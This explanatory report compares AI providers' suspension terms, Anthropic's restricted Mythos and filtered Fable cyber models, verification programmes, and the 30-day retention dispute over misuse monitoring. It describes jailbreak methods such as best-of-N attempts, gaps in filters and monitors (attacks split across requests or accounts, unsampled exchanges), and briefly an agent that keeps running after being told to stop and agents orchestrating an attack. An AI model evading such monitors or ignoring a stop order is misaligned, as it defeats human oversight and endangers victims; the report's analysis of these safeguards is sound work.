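Anthropic's standard terms for businesses give it broad powers too. The version in force in October 2026 was still dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*. ConductAtlas found similar clauses at 250 of the 343 platforms it compared, so AI companies are not unusual in this. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's two documents.

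| | OpenAI's standard agreement, May 2025 | OpenAI's security addendum | Anthropic's commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | A legal requirement, a breach, or a security emergency | Whatever OpenAI considers necessary to protect its services or business | A suspected breach, a risk to the service, a legal bar, a material rise in costs, or the loss of a supplier |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts to notify first, unless OpenAI needs to act at once | None mentioned | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, not necessarily beforehand |
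| Return of access | OpenAI helps restore it promptly after the customer fixes the problem | OpenAI may set new conditions | Reasonable efforts once the cause is gone |
| Money | Liability generally limited to 12 months' payments | No refund | No liability for losses from a suspension |
| Ending the contract | A serious breach that lasts 30 days after notice, or insolvency | OpenAI may end access to the programme at its discretion | 30 days' notice without a reason, or immediately if the law forbids the service |

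Anthropic can suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong, for example because serving it has become much more expensive. In most cases, though, Anthropic must "reasonably" believe that one of the listed grounds for suspension exists. The customer can dispute whether that belief was reasonable, but it has very little to dispute under OpenAI's "sole discretion" standard.

OpenAI's standard agreement gives customers more security against termination, because OpenAI can't end it early without cause. But if OpenAI ends it over a breach, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment is due immediately. OpenAI may also share information about abusive content with others when reasonably necessary to prevent harm. If it has misjudged the content, the mistake could harm the customer's reputation as well as its access.

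Google's policy for generative AI, as ConductAtlas quotes it, allows Google to suspend or terminate access for violations. For severe or repeated violations, Google may also suspend or end the user's whole Google Account. A sole trader who keeps email and documents in that account could lose them along with access to the model. Businesses that buy Google's models through its cloud service have a separate contract.

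None of the OpenAI or Anthropic documents in the table provides for an appeal to someone independent within the company. The formal remedy is private arbitration, in which a neutral person decides the case instead of a court. Customers must generally try to settle the dispute before starting arbitration, for 45 days with Anthropic and 60 with OpenAI, and a small firm whose product has stopped working may not survive that long.

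Anthropic's terms allow either side to ask a court for equitable relief, which includes orders to do or stop doing something. A customer could seek an order restoring access during the dispute, though a judge might well refuse. OpenAI's May 2025 exception for court orders covers only unauthorised use, abuse of its services and infringement of intellectual property, so it mainly helps OpenAI.

### How often appeals succeed

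Both companies accept appeals outside these contracts. ConductAtlas reports that users suspended under OpenAI's usage policies can appeal through a content moderation review. Banned Anthropic users can also request a review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful ones.

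Bans rose almost eightfold, while the share of appeals that succeeded went from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have been banning more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals don't show which. They also don't give an error rate, because people appealed only about 3.5% of the bans. Many of the other accounts probably belonged to spammers who saw no point in trying, but some honest users also give up. Anthropic doesn't separate businesses from individuals or report how long a review takes, though the delay may matter as much as the result to a company with customers waiting.

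### Whether the law gives a right to reasons

Three EU laws seem relevant, but none clearly gives an API customer a right to notice, reasons and an appeal. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because it requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall under the Act, but doesn't mention the API. A court could read the Act differently, but for now API customers can't count on it.

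The Platform-to-Business Regulation has the rules such a business would want, including reasons for a suspension, generally 30 days' notice before termination, and a complaints process at larger platforms. But it protects firms that reach consumers through an online marketplace, app store or similar service, whereas a company that builds its own product on a hosted model is buying from a supplier. The Regulation might help a firm that sells to consumers inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow it to remove a custom version of ChatGPT "at any time for any reason without notice", which could conflict with the Regulation if the maker was using that version to sell to Europeans.

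The Data Act deals mainly with access to data and switching between cloud services. Where it covers a hosted model, it could help a customer move its data to another provider, but it doesn't oblige the old provider to keep serving that customer.

In the United States, a business customer depends largely on its contract. California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It implies a duty of good faith in every contract, so a customer could challenge a suspension imposed dishonestly. But courts are reluctant to use that duty to override a power the contract expressly grants, and "sole discretion" is about as explicit as contract wording can be. A customer large enough to negotiate can try to add requirements for notice, reasons and a deadline for review before it signs.

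## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable: fewer safeguards for approved partners, more for everyone else

OpenAI's security programme was open to individuals from the start, but when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to organisations it had selected, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Other security teams could not apply for a Mythos model under published requirements until October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable, a model of the same class, to everyone, with filters that keep customers from using its most dangerous capabilities.

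### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its models, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

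Mythos Preview is a general model, but within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not restrict them. The company wanted the owners of important software to find and fix its flaws first.

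Outsiders can check some of the evidence. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) looked up a flaw that Anthropic had reported in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found the fix, dated 25 March, in code about 27 years old. He also quotes an Anthropic experiment in which an earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified here. The increase in working exploits supports his view better than the thousands of flaws do, because a flaw that nobody can exploit does little harm.

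On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice mainly by the damage an attack could do. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wanted to include industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare, and it consulted the US government. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. The announcement doesn't list them, but the requirements Anthropic later published for professional attack testers give some idea: background checks on staff, devices the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

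ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries. According to the TechCrunch report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, a Financial Times source named fourteen of the countries: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in western Europe.

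### The same model under two names

In the June expansion notice, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release of a model with those abilities, under two names. Fable 5 was for all customers, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

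The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. It meant the safeguards it launched to be strong, and admitted that they were imprecise and would catch harmless requests.

The safeguards are filters outside the model, which Anthropic calls classifiers. In June they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead of Fable, and Anthropic told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average may understate how often security testers trigger the filters. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly said that Fable 5 handed every turn to Opus 4.8 when he tried it on authorised, multi-step hacking.

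O'Reilly's result is also evidence that the filters worked on the day of release. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack them, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. O'Reilly's test counts against a prediction by Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, that the safeguards would fail against even lazy attackers. The Institute's progress, however, suggests that skilled attackers with more time could succeed. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

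A failure of Fable's classifiers would be serious because Fable and Mythos share a model. Anyone who gets a request past the classifiers can use the same abilities that approved partners have. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training, which gives less protection against dual-use requests because they often don't look malicious.

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters twice. (Both models were also offline for a time from 12 June under a US government order.) With version 5.1, released on 31 August, it began letting Fable look for flaws in software. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists three kinds of work that still go to an Opus model: penetration testing, building exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the security filters.

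Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, its security filters blocked about 60% fewer requests than those of 5.1, and its biology filters about 40% fewer, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Combined with the earlier reduction, this would leave security blocks at about a sixth of the June level, but Anthropic measured the two reductions on different sets of products, so they may not compound. Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones.

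### A request for an exploit, sent to each model

An electricity company's security tester finds an outdated office server and wants a working exploit to convince the managers that the server needs replacing. The company owns the server and has authorised the test.

If the tester asks Fable 5.2 to build an exploit, a classifier detects the request and blocks it. In most of Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 then answers automatically. Companies that use the API have to set up this substitution themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 4.8 has its own security safeguards, so the tester may get a weaker exploit, general advice or a refusal.

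With Mythos 5.2, the answer depends on what Anthropic has approved the company for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, Defense Access, the tester can confirm that the flaw exists but needs the next level, Red Team Access, to build an exploit. At that level, the filters should let the request through and Mythos can write the exploit. If the target were the system that controls the power grid, the company might need the third level, Specialized Access. Even at the highest level, the biology filters stay on, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks and refusals. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes Mythos 5.2 as having none of Fable's restrictions.

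Approval mainly gives testers permission to use a model with fewer safeguards, rather than access to a stronger one. On a test with 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. In a footnote found by Mediasat, Anthropic rates the two models about equal on its other tests of this ability. Restricting only Mythos would therefore achieve little, and Anthropic's programme also controls the safeguards on its recent Opus and Sonnet models.

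### Applying for Mythos

The three levels date from 6 October. Before then, the Cyber Verification Program had a single level and didn't include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Break-in tests of power grids, flight systems or payments between banks |
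| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| What the applicant shows | Identity or company records, and a description of the work | Also professional credentials or evidence of past work | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

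Independent researchers do better under Anthropic's program than under OpenAI's Daybreak. Every level includes Mythos 5.2, so an individual with Defense Access can use Anthropic's strongest security model with fewer filters, while the equivalent Daybreak tier doesn't reduce filters on OpenAI's newest models. Freelance penetration testers can't get the level they need from either company as individuals. Registering a firm may help. A small firm without an accreditation needs either two certified testers, which rules out most people who work alone, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, which a single good researcher could earn.

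Anthropic checks credentials against public registers where it can, but asks organisations to attest to their own security controls. A careless company could attest without checking properly, though the rules on API keys limit the damage. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys at all. An organisation that exceeds the user cap on Anthropic's developer platform loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

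A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, and one that doesn't qualify for the level it requested gets any lower level it does qualify for. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion", the phrase OpenAI uses, but ties this to activity that violates its policies, which gives a customer slightly more grounds to contest a decision.

Some companies can use Mythos without joining. In August, Anthropic started running Claude Security, its code-scanning service, on Mythos 5. Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their own code and list its flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair that a person must approve. They never write instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model towards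 an attack. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on the same principle. A hospital with no security researchers probably needs such a service more than it needs direct access, and it doesn't have to persuade anybody that it is trustworthy. The restriction offers less protection when a customer scans code that others also run, because an attacker could also use the description of an unrepaired flaw.

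### Biologists

Before Fable, Anthropic's biology filters covered a narrow set of weapons-related questions. Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

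This excluded scientists whom Anthropic had been trying to attract. Its programme of free credits for scientists had mostly supported biology. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted places to research groups, but said those working in biology and chemistry would have to stay on Opus models.

Anthropic had meanwhile refined the filter to fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Requests about research and drug development still went to Opus. By November the filters had little effect on scientists in general and mainly hindered the biologists whose work they were built to catch. On one test of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to the tasks that the filters interrupted.

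The filter can also make studies harder to replicate, because it sends some requests to Opus and a single study can then contain answers from two models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and each switch to Opus.

Biologists who need more can turn to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives professionals a version of Mythos with filters adapted to research and development, but keeps the security filters. In June, Anthropic planned to start with a few researchers from a range of organisations, covering basic science and work towards treatments. It had enrolled the first participants by late August. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only in September, but by November Anthropic was telling life-science researchers that they could apply.

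Anthropic's launch posts don't explain how it vets these institutions. For security work, it lists the certificates, headcounts and reports it wants to see, so a firm can judge its chances before applying. University laboratories have no comparable list for biology. Publishing one might help a malicious applicant prepare, but Anthropic accepted that risk for applicants who build exploits.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was narrower in one respect as of mid-2026, because it was open only to selected institutions that already had a service agreement with the company. Applications went through an institution's account representative, so a small laboratory without a contract had no obvious way to apply. OpenAI looked at an institution's biosafety, security controls and intended use. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use subjects,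 but the models still blocked anything associated with weapons. OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic about what it examined, although it didn't say what standard an institution had to meet.

### How much of the head start went into repairs

The argument for Project Glasswing is that defenders who started in April would have a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

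By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Repairs were much slower. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of these flaws had been fixed.

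The ledger may not cover the same flaws as the partners' 10,000, so the 217 can't be read as the partners' total. A large company may repair its own code without a public entry, and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Even so, the count would have to be very far off to change the conclusion. Anthropic itself had said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws.

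That bottleneck is partly a shortage of people. Willison recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports before Mythos was announced. Many of the reports were good, so he couldn't ignore them. Anthropic has offered help, including a $35 million fund in August for securing open-source software, but the fund consists of Claude credits, like the $100 million it promised in April. More of the money should probably have been cash, because credits pay for more scanning and for draft repairs but not for a volunteer's time to read the drafts.

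Well-staffed projects have gained more. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that each round of work with its models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find, and that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. So a project that has looked for flaws with these models all year still has some that the next model can find.

Unrepaired flaws are a reason to keep attackers away from a model like Mythos for longer, so the low repair count doesn't mean Anthropic should have released it to everyone in April. But approved partners' head start in finding flaws lasted less than five months, because from 31 August any Fable 5.1 customer could use that model to look for them. Turning a flaw into an attack remained restricted, and this is the part of the partners' head start that still matters. It will last only until somebody offers a comparable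 model without filters, which Anthropic forecasts could happen from December 2026 onwards.

### Whom the list favoured

All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and most are among the largest companies in their industries. Some sell security products, so early access to Mythos may have helped them against smaller competitors as well as attackers. Anthropic chose the partners privately, and when it launched Mythos 5 in June, it was still only planning to let security organisations apply "in a more systematic manner".

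Anthropic says it chose partners by how many people an attack on their software would hurt. This is a sensible way to use a scarce and dangerous tool, because a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many organisations that will never have access to Mythos, including small ones abroad. But this criterion guarantees that the partners will be large suppliers, and it does nothing for software that a hospital or a town council has written for itself.

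The June expansion addressed part of the objection by adding partners from more countries and several neglected industries. Most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to others. But outsiders can't check how many were small or foreign, because Anthropic didn't publish their names. International access also didn't extend immediately to the next model, Mythos 5.1. At the end of August, after the government order, it was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

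The October rules were a better solution than the longer list because applicants no longer have to be noticed first. A small firm can now read what Anthropic requires, apply, and try again if it fails. Anthropic still makes the decision, and the government still helps review the most sensitive cases.

### The pause on general release

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers keep access to Fable 5.2, which is already out.

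This is a change from June, when Anthropic released Fable with filters it knew were too broad and promised to refine them later. It had also just reported far fewer blocks with no loss of robustness, but filters that are adequate for one model may not be adequate for a stronger one.

The pause covers general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to approved customers first, as it did with Mythos Preview. Customers would then again need approval to use the strongest model at all, not just to have the filters block fewer of its answers. A company outside the verification programmes would have to wait until Anthropic judged its own filters good enough.

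## Keeping records of use: the dispute over 30-day retention

The filters that Anthropic wants to improve before its next general release check each request as it arrives, so they can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. To find such an attack, a provider has to compare requests sent over days or weeks, so somebody has to keep them. However, many regulated businesses use hosted models under zero data retention (ZDR), which stops the provider from keeping requests. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on this conflict in the summer of 2026, but by December their arrangements for large customers looked much more alike.

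### Attacks that no single request reveals

*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, an Axios article, quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question during routine work, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

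The number of requests can reveal an attack. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A filter that examines each variation separately can only block it or miss it, but anyone who sees the whole series can tell that somebody is trying to beat the filter. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives such attacks as one reason for keeping records, along with government espionage and campaigns to extort money for stolen data.

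Stolen keys are harder to spot because a thief with a bank's secret key can send requests that look much like the bank's own. Only a comparison with the bank's usual traffic reveals the change. Anthropic has seen such thefts among its business customers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An honest customer's agent can also go wrong, for example by continuing after someone has told it to stop.

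A provider could find such patterns from counts or a filter's labels, without keeping the full text of every request. But it has to keep something, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thinks the two companies disagree mainly about how much original content an investigator needs besides those signals, and who should hold it.

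### Anthropic's rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its "covered models" for 30 days. These are the Fable and Mythos models, and any later model that Anthropic designates. The rule also applies to customers who buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic was already keeping, or for older Claude models.

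By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days except flagged content and anything the law requires it to keep. It can hold flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data.

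Customers with ZDR had to turn on retention for each workspace (a separately configured part of their account) in which they wanted to use Fable. A law firm could keep its clients' papers in a ZDR workspace with an older Opus model and open another workspace for Fable, but this would protect the papers only if employees always chose the right workspace.

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites Reuters and The Verge. The restriction applied to the list of models in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. The Free Press Journal reported that the other Claude models stayed available because they still had zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft worried that employees might accidentally share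 confidential information, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would then have held a copy of the questions. The rule therefore left the public with less independent evidence about a powerful model.

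Banks, hospitals and law firms also had a legal problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a business that lets another company store sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on the safety of drugs. Those rules may exclude even a careful and discreet Anthropic reviewer. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by the provider is awkward for European firms to approve under the EU's data protection law.

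In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but considered retention essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

That is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic settled on 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has argued only for storing data for "a meaningful period of time". If an attacker waits five weeks between steps, the record of one step could be deleted before the next. Keeping records longer would catch more of these attackers, but would also leave more private material for a hacker to steal or a court to demand.

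### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI made its competing offer on 19 August, about a week after Anthropic's risk report. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promised to keep ZDR available and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests. Early testers included Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

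Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, written by a technology consultancy, summarises OpenAI's instructions for setting the system up. Together with OpenAI's preview, it gives the following sequence:

1. A filter examines the customer's request and the model's answer.
2. If the filter refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
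3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the record earlier. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the location, but no copy.
4. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, and the customer gets the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own data, and can share some of it with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

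A 30-day record therefore exists under OpenAI's "zero" retention too, although the customer holds it and it covers only some exchanges. This exposes less private material than Anthropic's rule but may also catch less misuse. Each of Houze's two questions could look innocent enough to pass the filter, and if the sampling rule also missed them, the software couldn't connect them. OpenAI's preview doesn't give the sampling rate, so outsiders can't estimate how often this would happen.

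OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. The law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps suspicious images for staff to check even under ZDR. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers. OpenAI can then apply one of two arrangements:

- **Private Retention** stores content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff don't read it unless the law requires them to.
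- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep content that its filters flag and have staff read it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Safety Retention lets OpenAI impose on a single suspicious customer a retention requirement similar to the one Anthropic imposed on everyone. A targeted rule is better for honest customers. But OpenAI has to suspect a customer before it starts keeping their requests, and the written notice warns customers who are guilty.

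### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and Anthropic's software scans them there. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group for the largest US banks. Help Net Security described these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, so Anthropic's claim that the design answers customers' concerns may not hold for others.

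The public beta opened on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but hold the encryption keys. She adds that the software makes occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks and opens a "Safety Case" when it finds any. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that a case includes its status, the category of harm and the reference numbers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The customer's security staff look up the conversations, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic.

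For customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and expects the customer's storage bill to be small. Staff time is probably the larger burden, since a ten-person legal software firm may have nobody to review security alerts, a job for which a big bank already employs people. Organisations request access through a form, and Anthropic decides which of them are eligible.

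### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can store it in their own cloud accounts. Less accurate coverage, such as the headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), gave the impression that Anthropic had abandoned its rule. When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic encouraged this reading by describing EFS as giving "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)".

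Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that in November 30-day retention was still the default for every covered model, which then meant versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. If a customer does nothing, its conversations are still stored by Anthropic or by the cloud company it buys from.

The one real exception lets eligible customers use the three Fable models with ZDR for a limited time, until they move to EFS. It covers their internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Mythos isn't included. The usage rules and the filters on individual requests still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception.

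The exception is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential. For these customers, Anthropic gave up the stored record before the replacement was ready. The risk may be modest, since Anthropic selects the customers and most are presumably established companies that aren't planning attacks. But thieves particularly want such companies' keys, and stolen keys were one of Anthropic's main reasons for the rule. Competition from OpenAI probably influenced the decision.

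### Who holds the records and who can act on them

The table compares Anthropic's default with the two schemes in which the customer stores the data.

| | Anthropic's 30-day default | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google for customers of their AI platforms | In the customer's own cloud storage | In the customer's own cloud storage |
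| What the customer or provider keeps for 30 days | All prompts and answers | Exchanges that a filter refers or a sampling rule selects | All prompts and answers |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer |
| What the provider's staff see | Nothing by default; the text of flagged conversations, through a logged procedure | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and data about the monitoring, without the text |
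| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer reads the content; OpenAI judges from the alert | The customer's security staff, who report back |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic can suspend the customer | OpenAI can suspend the customer; the customer can deal with its own users | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic keeps its contractual power to suspend |

None of the three hides the content from the provider's software, which has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the customer stores it. The Batch's article distinguishes "Our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". Customers therefore have to trust that the software sends out only what the provider says it does. In September, neither company had published an independent audit showing this.

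The two customer-held schemes work best when the customer is a victim. If a thief uses a bank's key, the bank wants to find out and knows enough to tell the thief's requests from its own. But if the customer is a front company set up by criminals, the alert goes to the criminals, who also control the evidence. The provider still gets its own alert and can suspend the account, but it can't read the conversations to check the customer's explanation.

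An attacker may also split the work among accounts at several companies, leaving part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic's announcement cites the need to compare accounts as a reason for keeping records, but it doesn't explain how EFS would compare accounts belonging to different customers.

### The state of both systems in December 2026

On 22 September, OpenAI began phasing in Private Safety Processing, the safety arrangement that projects with ZDR generally need for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for September. By late November, its documentation referred customers to an appendix of that paper for details of Private Retention.

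EFS is in public beta for eligible customers who buy from Anthropic directly or through Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come. Companies including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately before the beta.

OpenAI is also trying to close the gap between what its staff and its systems can access. On 25 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted outside a piece of isolated hardware, and others can verify the hardware's security. Only a small group of companies has access, and OpenAI hasn't announced a date for a wider launch (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026).

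Misuse filters would presumably have to run inside the same hardware, which would make them harder to correct when they go wrong. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a problem because the customer checked the old version and now has to trust a new one.

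### What each kind of record can prove

The records in this dispute exist to help a provider detect misuse. To supervise its own staff, a customer needs a separate **audit log** of who signed in, who used which key, who changed a permission and what the software did on the company's systems. Buying a model with good misuse detection doesn't supply one. Gogia, for example, calls Private Safety Processing misuse detection rather than a forensic record for the business. He adds that ZDR leaves investigation to the customer.

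Suppose a criminal breaks into a hospital with code that Fable wrote, and investigators trace the code to a key belonging to an insurance company. If Anthropic still has the conversation, it can show that someone used the key at a certain time, what they asked for and what Fable answered. It can't show who was typing, whether anyone ran the code, or whether the hospital had agreed to a test.

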